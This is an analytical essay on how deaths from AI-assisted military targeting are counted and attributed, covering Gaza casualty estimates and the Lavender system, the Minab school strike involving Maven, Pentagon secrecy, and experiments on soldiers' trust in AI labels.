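Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, keeps the main count of deaths. *The mortality in Gaza in July—September 2014*, a study of an earlier war, describes how hospitals record them. A doctor fills in a form by hand with the person's name, age, and place and cause of death. If someone under 60 is dead on arrival, a forensic doctor examines the body and questions the family. In the first months of the current war, the ministry counted only bodies that reached hospitals, according to Arab News' *Gaza war death toll could be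 40 percent higher, says study*. It later accepted reports from relatives through an online survey.

The ministry began publishing lists of the dead, with names, ages and identity numbers, in October 2023. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues report that the first list covered 6,746 people killed by 26 October 2023 and the seventh covered 40,716 killed by 7 October 2024. If a whole family died under a collapsed building, there may have been nobody to take the bodies to a hospital or report the deaths online. UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) attributes widespread under-recording to the collapse of the health system and other basic infrastructure.

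The ministry also seems to have added many deaths late. At the end of 2024, the UN was reporting 45,541 deaths. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) later gave the ministry's figure up to 5 January 2025 as about 49,090. Five more days of war can explain only a small part of the difference, so most of it was probably older deaths that the ministry recorded later. This affects comparisons between periods of the war, because the ministry has had longer to find deaths from earlier periods.

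### Estimating the deaths on no list

Capture-recapture, a method biologists first used to count animals, estimates how many deaths are missing from every list. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains how to estimate the total number of deaths from the overlap between two lists.

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list of relatives' reports has 500, and 300 people are on both. The hospitals recorded 300 of the 500 people whom relatives reported, or 60%. If they also recorded 60% of all the dead, their 600 names are 60% of a total of 1,000.

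```
estimated total = list A × list B ÷ people on both lists
                = 600 × 500 ÷ 300
                = 1,000
```

The two lists together name 800 different people, so the estimate adds 200 whom nobody recorded.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Otherwise, the overlap is misleading. In the table below, 1,000 people have died in each case.

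| | Independent lists | The same deaths tend to reach both lists | Relatives mostly report deaths that hospitals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital list | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Relatives' list | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| On both | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 750 | 1,500 |

Either kind of dependence could have occurred in Gaza. A death near a working hospital, with surviving relatives who have internet access, is likely to appear on both lists, while a family killed together in an area under siege may appear on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But the ministry launched its online survey to find deaths it had missed, and relatives may have seen no need to report someone a hospital had already registered. That makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) adds that independence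 can also fail when both lists use the same data collection method.

Researchers must also match people correctly. If they miss 30 of the 300 matches because names are spelled differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,111. Identity numbers make this less of a problem in Gaza than in most wars.

A third list helps because researchers can check whether, among the people on it, the other two lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. Researchers can then account for this dependence in a statistical model, but they have to choose which dependences to include, and different choices can give very different totals. Adding lists also cannot reveal people who had no chance of appearing on any of them.

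The epidemiologist Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied the method to Gaza in *The Lancet* in January 2025. They compared the ministry's list of bodies identified in hospitals or morgues, its online survey of relatives, and obituaries on social media, according to Al-Monitor's *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll 40% higher than recorded* (2025). They estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries by 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count was about 40% below this estimate, so the estimate was about 65–70% above the count, not 40% above it as in Al-Monitor's headline.

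Spagat and colleagues point out that two of the three lists came from the ministry, and that other plausible models of the same data gave a wider range, from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the lower figure is well above the ministry's count of under 40,000. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the ministry had missed many deaths than of exactly how many it had missed.

### Asking households

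In the Gaza Mortality Survey, Spagat and colleagues estimated deaths without using the ministry's lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households at 200 sampling points. In each, they asked one person to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each of them. Listing the household first made it harder to add dead cousins or neighbours, whom another household might also report. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match the pre-war population, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 34.7% lower.

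The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from there. If death rates were higher among people who stayed, the true total could be 7% to 27% higher. The survey also missed households in which everyone had died, and it counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The estimate may also be too high, because one team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Leaving out that team's results lowers the estimate to 64,100, which is still well above the ministry's total. Spagat and colleagues found no sign of bad data and noted that the team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families.

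The survey and the capture-recapture study cover different periods and have different weaknesses, but both suggest that the ministry missed between a third and two-fifths of violent deaths. Their agreement is good evidence for that range. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues' estimate of 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024 (70,614 to 87,504) adds little because they took their assumptions about underreporting from Jamaluddine's study, though they describe the estimate's closeness to the survey as mutual validation. If the 45,541 reported deaths were 59% of the true number, as Jamaluddine's study implies, the total would be about 77,000.

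By June 2026, the ministry had reported more than 72,000 deaths since October 2023, according to *Patterns of trauma and burn injuries and their management outcomes* (2026). Adding the same proportion of missing deaths to this figure would be a mistake, because the ministry may since have recorded many of the deaths it had missed by January 2025 and may have recorded a different share of later ones.

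### How many of the dead were fighters

The ministry's totals do not separate fighters from civilians. Abraham reports in *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians, per Israel's own data* that Israeli officials generally claimed one or two civilians had died for every militant, which would make civilians 50% to 67% of the dead.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 the army had listed 7,330 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as certainly dead and 1,570 as "probably dead", a total of about 8,900. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone the army had not named was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

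Like American drone counts, the calculation gives unidentified people a default label, but here that label is civilian. The army must have killed some fighters it could not name, including new recruits and members of smaller groups, so 83% is not a true minimum. But the official claims would require many such deaths. A ratio of two civilians to one militant would mean that the army killed about 8,800 fighters it could not name, nearly as many as it could name, and a ratio of one to one would mean about 17,600.

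Two other errors would make the civilian share higher than 83%. The ministry's total was probably too low, and some of the named men may not have been fighters. A source told +972 Magazine that for each man the army was sure it had killed, the database held a piece of intelligence to justify that entry. That intelligence may be good evidence that the man is dead, but it doesn't necessarily show that he was a fighter. If Lavender or an analyst wrongly marked him as a militant, his death could appear in the database as a success. The journalists obtained the numbers without the names, so they could not look the men up in the ministry's lists or ask their families about them.

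The household survey offers a partial check. Spagat and colleagues estimate that women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of violent deaths (50.4% to 61.9%). Some teenagers may have fought, but nearly all of this group must have been civilians. A one-to-one ratio of civilians to fighters would therefore require almost every man aged 18 to 64 who died to have been a fighter. Even then, the survey's central estimate implies more civilians than fighters.

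A rougher calculation compares men with women of the same age. The survey's estimates are 32,900 violent deaths among men aged 18 to 64 and 16,600 among women. If civilian men faced the same risk as women, and Gaza had about as many men as women, the extra 16,300 men would have been fighters. That is 22% of all violent deaths, leaving 78% as civilians, though sampling error alone allows for about 9,000 to 23,000 fighters. Assuming equal risk probably overstates the number of fighters. In the survey's sample, 31 boys aged 12 to 17 had died violently, compared with 11 girls, and fighting probably doesn't explain most of that gap. Boys and men may have spent more time outside, looking for food or digging people out of the rubble.

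The database figure of 83% is thus much closer than a one-to-one ratio to what the survey suggests, but none of these figures is precise. The civilian share of deaths also changed during the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from Acled, which tracks armed conflict, for the months after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. An average for the whole war does not show such changes, which could result from different rules, targets or tactics even if the software stayed the same.

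### Who gains from a higher or lower count

Hamas gains sympathy abroad when the reported civilian toll is high, and its government runs the ministry that counts the dead. Spagat and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, as an example of claims that the ministry had inflated its figures. Hamas might also want to hide its military losses, and a list that does not identify fighters lets it do so.

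The ministry publishes victims' names, which makes its count unusually easy to check. Airwars compared names it had gathered independently with the official lists. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* matched the lists with the records of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees by identity number. According to DW, a comparison with obituaries found that the ministry had left out many names and added none. Obituaries reveal missing deaths better than invented ones, because many real deaths have no obituary. The household survey is a stronger test of the total. Women, children and older people make up 54.0% of the deaths in the ministry's count, close to the survey's 56.2%. Some entries could still be wrong, but two studies found too few deaths on the lists, which is very hard to reconcile with large-scale inflation. +972 Magazine reports that even the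 Israeli military considers the ministry's totals reliable.

Relatives may call a dead fighter a civilian to protect the family from reprisals or to protect his reputation. They may also report a false death if they expect aid in return. The survey's interviewers told people they would receive no material benefit, and the average household recorded had 4.9 members, compared with 5.5 in the population, so people do not seem to have invented dead relatives. These checks support the count of deaths, but they would not reveal whether a young man who died had fought.

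Israel has the opposite incentive, because a high number of dead fighters suggests that the war is succeeding and makes the civilian share look smaller. Officers who plan strikes also have a personal reason to record the men they killed as militants. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and reality. A secret database is probably more reliable than a press statement, because commanders need to know how many enemies are left, but the same officers may supply the information for both. Outsiders could test the database by comparing its names with the ministry's lists, but Israel has not published those names. *When Military Targeting of Hamas Combatants Was Misrepresented as Genocide* (2024), which defends Israel's targeting, notes that for long periods the two sides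 either did not release estimates of the fighters killed or did not have them.

The officers who described Lavender also had motives that could have biased their accounts. B. said he spoke partly because he thought the policy endangered Israelis in the long run, which gave him a reason to stress its worst features. Officers who had approved strikes might also prefer to blame a machine or their superiors. The lecture and the book support their description of how the software works, but outsiders would need the army's files to verify the 90% figure, the 20-second checks and the civilian limits.

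### Earlier Gaza wars as a baseline

The 2014 and May 2021 wars in Gaza are poor baselines, even though the place, the main armed groups and the ministry that counts the dead are the same. Israel said it also used AI in the 2021 war, which headlines called the first "AI War". The 2014 war came before these tools, but Israel fought it under very different rules.

The officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October 2023, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target and accepted far more civilian deaths for each one. According to RUSI, the air force also used to run out of known targets after a few weeks. In 2019 Israel announced a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a stock of targets in advance. Any increase in targets from 2014 to 2023 would therefore partly reflect the work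 of more people.

The age and sex of those killed changed sharply. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues report that in 2000–2022, 92% of Palestinians killed in the conflict were male and 56% were men aged 20 to 40. On the ministry's first list from October 2023, about 40% were female and 24% were men aged 20 to 40. This looks like a shift from attacks on fighters to attacks that killed whole households.

But that list ends on 26 October. The officers said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's names about two weeks into the war, which would be around 21 October, after most of the period the list covers. If so, the approval cannot explain most of the change. AI may still have contributed, because the Gospel was probably already in use and officers had been using Lavender as an additional source. B. gave a simpler explanation for the first week, saying that the army attacked "almost without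 considering collateral damage". The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved Lavender's list, while others said it went on for longer.

Even a perfect death count would not resolve this because, as in Somalia, it would not show which strikes had used the software. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used the Gospel or Lavender. Investigators could find out from the army's strike logs, but they would then have to work out what the army would have done without these tools. It might have struck fewer homes because it had fewer names, or it might have bombed whole districts with less idea of who was inside.

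No one can neatly divide the deaths between the Lavender software and the army's policy, because each increased the effect of the other. Without Lavender, an order to attack every junior member of Hamas would have produced a much shorter list of targets, since the army did not know who most of them were. If the army had kept its earlier rule against bombing junior militants at home, Lavender's list of 37,000 names would have led to far fewer deaths.

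## The Minab school strike: when the deployer holds the evidence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Investigators have since established in detail who the victims were, but why the United States attacked the school is much less clear, because the US military holds most of the evidence and has not published its inquiry.

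### Counting the dead

Iranian death tolls rose quickly as rescuers dug through the rubble. According to Airwars (2026), the state broadcaster reported within hours that 40 people had died, and the next day an education official said 149 pupils had died. State media later gave a total of 168. American reports in March also varied. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175.

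In April the county prosecutor lowered the death toll to 156. His list had 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus. The blast had damaged many of the bodies so badly that only DNA tests could identify them.

Airwars adds a name from a government official to its minimum count only after it finds an independent source. It first confirmed 152 deaths, then raised its minimum to 157, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press (AP) report published by Gulf News. The mission counted 22 of those deaths at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

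Iran's government benefits from a high toll, but its own prosecutor lowered the figure by 12, and Airwars reached nearly the same number by checking names. The count is therefore about as reliable as any in this field.

### Who fired, and at what

The missiles were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has, as a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted on 11 March. By then, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump had told reporters he thought Iran had done it. Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an American official told the AP for a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has come closest to a public admission. In May its commander said the inquiry had "correlated" the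 strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The UN mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building, so neither a stray missile nor a blast at the compound explains the deaths. The strike was precise in the technical sense that Dorsey and Moffett criticize, and more accurate missiles would not have saved anyone.

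The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. It said the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission had good evidence about the building, but its view of what American officers knew is harder to assess because it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In the replies Gulf News quotes, they criticized the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and offered no other account of the strike.

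If the mission is right about recklessness, the Minab strike is hard to classify as either a harmful error or harm that the attacker foresaw and accepted. The officers would not have known they were hitting a school, but they would have accepted a risk that their information was wrong. Anyone who claims that AI reduces errors has to specify how they count such a case.

### What officials say the inquiry found

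Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September 2026, based on information from people involved in the Pentagon's review. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account.

American databases had listed the site as military for years. Judging by commercial satellite images, the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base were apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting, and the analyst's remarks never reached the people who planned the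 strike.

One possible reason nobody updated the entry is that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on missiles and other countries (The New York Times, 2026).

Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that once took hours took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they expected this.

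Palantir replied that no evidence shows its software caused the mistake, and that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. AI could still have contributed to the deaths even if all of this is true. If the software met its specification, but its users stopped checking because they thought the software was checking for them, the people and the software together may have done worse than the people would have alone.

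Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts built in, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is difficult to fit with Bloomberg's account, in which staff expected a warning that the software was not necessarily designed to give. The two reports may describe different programs, or different people at different stages. It matters which is right, because adding alerts might help if the software lacked them but would do little if officials ignored the ones they had.

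According to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynetnews, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not verified it sufficiently. That finding seems to describe a strike on a person, whereas the leaks describe a strike on a building with an outdated label. The two accounts could both be true if someone reported a commander at the compound and the old database still listed the school as part of it.

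The officials who spoke to reporters also had interests to protect. Someone at Central Command might prefer to blame software or staff cuts, and an intelligence officer might prefer to blame planners who ignored a warning. Several news organisations have reported the outdated database, which makes that part of the account more credible, although they may have relied on the same sources.

It is unclear whether a language model had any part in the strike. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. It also reported that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that attributes the strike to outdated data and Maven's place in the process rather than to a language model. Anthropic's chief executive,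 Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..."). Even a supplier may therefore not know whether a particular strike used its product.

### Would people have made the same mistake?

One defence of Maven is that people working from the same outdated data would also have attacked the school. The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, and American planners had made a similar mistake without AI in May 1999, when a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases used to check for such mistakes did not have the embassy's new location.

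Critics of Maven reply that analysts with more time would have noticed the playground. The evidence was easy to find, and one analyst had already seen changes at the site. But the military had about nine years to correct its database and didn't. More time in February 2026 would have helped only if someone had used it to look at recent images or search the other system.

The first argument's baseline is a campaign with the same speed and data but without the software, while the second's is a slower campaign. But the speed depended largely on Maven, which CSIS reports helped US forces strike ten times as many targets in a day as they could before. Without it, they might have attacked only about 100 of the 1,000 targets on the list in the first 24 hours, and the compound in Minab might not have been among them. Planners would have chosen those targets by importance, and no outsider knows where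 the compound ranked.

A delay might have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the mistake. Airwars cites parents who said the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice that the school was closing. Teachers were still waiting for families to collect their children. If the same missiles had hit the building the next day, it would probably have been empty. The targeting error would have been the same, but it might never have appeared in any record of civilian deaths.

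The public evidence favours the critics. A quick look at a recent image would probably have raised doubts, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for further confirmation. But this is a judgement about what competent analysts could have done. It doesn't establish how often they actually catch such mistakes, and the history of the entry is not encouraging on that point.

The target file should show who entered the military label, when anyone last reviewed it, and what evidence they used. The software's logs should show whether an alert appeared, who dismissed it, and how long anyone spent on the site. If someone dismissed an alert within seconds, the problem was how people responded to the software. If no alert appeared and nobody opened a recent image, over-reliance becomes more likely.

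Those records would explain Minab, but testing the counterfactual requires evidence from other targets. Investigators could compare sites that analysts reviewed for an hour with sites reviewed for a few minutes. Suppose analysts removed 10 of 200 targets (5%) after long reviews and 8 of 800 (1%) after short ones. That would suggest that review time matters. However, analysts may spend longer on sites they already doubt, so investigators would also need to know why some sites got more attention. If removal rates were about the same for similar sites, the first argument would look stronger.

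Published accuracy figures for Maven don't help much here because they measure how well it recognises objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. At Minab, the database had the building's location right, and the mistake was about who used it.

### One disaster among 13,500 strikes

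By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran, and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people told The Washington Post that both militaries were using Maven. Hudson, citing Reuters, put the number of American strikes at 13,500.

We can't tell how safe or dangerous Maven is from one school hit in 13,500 strikes, or from the 123 children who died there. If one strike in 100 hit the wrong kind of site, there would have been 135 such errors, and if one in 10,000 did, there would have been one or two. The public would probably have heard about Minab in either case because so many children died there, while an error that destroyed an empty warehouse might never have made the news.

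The denominator is also uncertain. A mistake about what a building is used for is an error about a target, so errors could be counted per target rather than per strike. Israel's figures imply almost two strikes per target. If the American ratio was similar, 13,500 strikes would mean fewer than 8,000 targets. The numerator is disputed too, since Central Command denies responsibility for the strike in Lamerd.

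If one in 1,000 strikes hit a misidentified civilian site, investigators with complete and accurate records would expect to find 13 or 14 such errors. In another war of the same size, with software that halved the error rate, they would expect about seven. But a difference as large as 14 against seven would arise by chance about one time in five even if the true rates were the same. Deaths per strike would be an even less reliable measure. Minab and Lamerd together account for about 1.3 deaths per 100 American strikes, but if the Minab school had been empty, that figure would have been below 0.2.

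A disaster that AI prevented would be no better evidence of an error rate. If Maven had flagged the school and an analyst had removed it from the list, Palantir could reasonably have presented the case as a success. But nobody could tell from that one case whether the analyst would have found the school anyway, or how many other schools the software had missed.

### What the US military controls

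Relatives, teachers and local officials knew who had been in the school at Minab, so outsiders could count the dead. But outsiders cannot rely on these people to reconstruct the decision to strike.

| Record | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Strike log | Which missiles hit the school and where planners had aimed them | Central Command's remark that the strike "correlated" with an American missile |
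| Video and damage assessment | What the military knew after the strike, and when | Anonymous accounts that staff knew within hours |
| Target file | The source and age of the military label, and any report of a commander | Anonymous accounts, which partly conflict |
| Records of AI use | What Maven recommended, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them | Anonymous accounts and Palantir's denial |
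| Inquiry | The investigators' evidence and conclusions | Leaks |

The Pentagon also decides when to release the inquiry. In March it opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. That is more independent than the coalition's old process, in which the assessing officer came from the command that had authorised the strike. But according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, which would mean that the command under investigation kept control of the result.

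More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked in March what role AI had played. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing the investigation. In July, CNN reported that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). That month, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

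In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect the Pentagon to release its findings before the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon still had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

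Officials have reason to be careful about what they write, too. CNN's source said Hegseth and the White House became upset with the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaders after the press reported an analysis that undermined Trump's account of how effective a US attack had been. The agency's director later lost his job, though the source's account does not prove that the analysis was the reason. Even so, an analyst who found an embarrassing error would probably remember what had happened when deciding what to write.

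Hudson reports that in March, without waiting for the inquiry, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. He also points out that when an AI-supported strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

### Fewer investigators, fewer recorded deaths

A law passed in 2017 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from its operations in the previous year, so the report due in May 2027 should cover Minab. The Pentagon must give the date, place and type of each operation and the number of casualties. The law does not require it to disclose whether planners used AI, so even a complete report could not support a comparison between strikes with and without Maven.

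In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan, which Lloyd Austin had ordered that January, to better protect civilians and improve the records of harm to them. The plan placed specialists in the military commands, set up the new centre for civilian protection, and called for standard reporting and a shared data system. These changes addressed many of the faults that McNerney and colleagues had found in the records from Iraq and Syria.

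The Pentagon began dismantling this work in 2025. According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg, the department's civilian harm teams lost roughly 90% of their staff in recent years and now have fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

The military adopted faster software and also cut the people who might have checked its output, which makes it harder to blame AI alone for Minab. The harm may have come from the combination. A force might do better with Maven than without it if it kept a full team of reviewers, but worse if it used Maven to replace them.

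The cuts also affect the official count. Suppose each member of Central Command's team can complete 20 assessments a year and one in five finds civilian harm. A team of ten would confirm 40 incidents a year and a team of one would confirm four, even if the bombing had not changed. The official count would fall by 90%, and the other 36 incidents would be in a backlog that few people read about. If the command introduced a new AI tool in the same year, a spokesman could credit the tool with the drop while quoting the official figures accurately.

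AFRICOM has gone further and stopped publishing estimates of how many people its strikes kill. Its earlier announcements were often unreliable, as after the 2018 strike near El Buur, but they gave journalists and Amnesty a claim to test. An announcement with no estimate cannot be wrong in the same way, and the strike adds zero to any total of the deaths AFRICOM has acknowledged.

### The case for secrecy

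The military has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this evidence. A target file can reveal how Americans learned about a site, including the names or positions of informants. Bloomberg's sources said the United States had little human intelligence from southern Iran. If there were only a few informants, even a vague description could help Iran identify one. Full-resolution video could show what American sensors can detect, and a list of targets would show Iran which sites the United States had found and which it had missed.

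Details of the software could also help an enemy. If Iran knew which features made Maven disqualify a target, it could paint a playground beside a missile launcher or register a barracks as a school on a public map. That would protect the launcher or barracks at first, but American officers might later distrust real signs of civilian use, which would put more schools at risk.

These arguments cover only part of what the Pentagon has withheld. The commercial satellite images are already available, and Iran knows that the building was a school. The Pentagon could, without exposing an informant, say how old the database entry was, whether an alert appeared and how many people reviewed the target. Protecting sources also doesn't explain why a release should wait for an election. Letting investigators finish interviewing witnesses was a good reason for delay in the spring but a weaker one once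 the report was nearly complete.

Confidential review could deal with much of the rest. Members of Congress with security clearances, or an inspector general, could read the target file and logs and publish brief findings. The annual report can already include a classified annex. Reviewers could settle whether CNN's or Bloomberg's account of the alerts was correct without disclosing how the alerts work.

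The public would still have to trust the reviewers, who would have to trust that the military had given them complete records. If Central Command had never logged who dismissed an alert, a security clearance would not help them find out. Reviewers also could not estimate the error rate from the Minab file alone. They would need files from ordinary strikes too, including ones nobody had complained about.

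### Using more AI to check targets

After Minab, Palantir gave Central Command more AI features for verifying targets. They recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that the features had already caught some anomalies.

This is a sensible use of software, because people get tired when they have to check the date of every image and compare thousands of sites with maps. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed Maven was already doing something close to this. But "some anomalies" could mean three misspelled place names or three schools, and the phrase doesn't indicate how many bad targets got through.

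For example, suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 sites that have become civilian. The new features flag 60 targets, including 15 of the 20. Palantir could truthfully say its software had found 15 dangerous mistakes. Analysts would also have to deal with 45 false alarms, and five civilian sites would remain on the list. Nobody would know about those five unless someone independently checked a sample of the 940 targets the software did not flag.

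The software's sources matter as much as its reasoning. If it checks the main database against records copied from that database, they will agree even when all of them are wrong. The software could have caught the mistake at Minab only if it had access to recent images, public maps or the analyst's remarks from 2019. Central Command could test the new features on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February 2026. Failure would be strong evidence against the features, but success would show little because the developers knew about Minab when they built them.

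A more useful test would mix many sites whose use had changed with real military sites, using only cases the developers had not seen. Central Command would need to record how many bad targets analysts caught with and without the new features, how long each review took, and what happened after each alert. If CNN's sources are right, officials ignored the earlier system's warnings to save time, so the new features could find every outdated record and still not prevent another strike like Minab.

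## Randomised experiments: simulated targeting and a courtroom trial

An experiment avoids disputes over casualty records because the researchers decide in advance who is harmless. They film an actor holding a camera, show the clip to a soldier, and record whether the soldier fires. They also randomly choose which clips carry an AI's labels, so a change in the rules of engagement cannot explain a difference between decisions made with and without the labels.

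Simulated targeting is less realistic than combat, partly because participants know that nobody will die. Each case also needs a right answer that is clear enough to set in advance, which excludes cases like the vehicle at Barisha. The researchers choose how many of the people on screen are armed and how many labels are wrong, and these proportions may differ from those in a real war. Every participant gets the same number of cases, so these experiments can measure errors per decision but not whether AI would lead a force to strike more often.

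### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and others had none.

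The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly, although the trainees had room to improve. In the sharper version of the first series, the published coefficients imply that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When he had a camera, they chose correctly only about 29% of the time and shot him in the remaining clips.

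A result that isn't statistically significant may not rule out a large effect. The coefficients give a rough estimate of the ratio between the odds of a right decision with correct labels and the odds with no labels. The odds are the number of right decisions for each wrong one, and a ratio of 1 means the odds were the same.

| Clips | Odds ratio, correct labels against none | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
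| First series, sharper video | 0.87 | 0.43 to 1.8 |
| First series, blurrier video | 2.0 | 0.71 to 5.6 |
| Second series, sharper video | 1.8 | 0.52 to 6.2 |
| Second series, blurrier video | 0.57 | 0.14 to 2.3 |
| All four combined | 1.1 | 0.68 to 1.8 |

These intervals are approximate. They assume that the three label conditions were about equally common and that decisions by the same trainee were independent.

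Suppose soldiers without labels get 20% of decisions wrong. The combined interval is compatible with correct labels cutting that error rate to 12% or raising it to 27%. For incorrect labels, the same calculation allows an increase to 29%. An army would care about any of these changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether it should buy the software. The results are, however, evidence against on-screen labels greatly changing soldiers' decisions, in either direction, when the soldiers can see the scene for themselves.

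Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them some could be wrong. They also think people may trust their own eyes more than unfamiliar software. The labels mostly named things that were visible anyway, such as a weapon or a vehicle. Software might help more, or do more harm, when it detects something the person has missed, as Maven did at Barisha.

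### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. People may act on a machine's wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. It can be just as deadly. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that output, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

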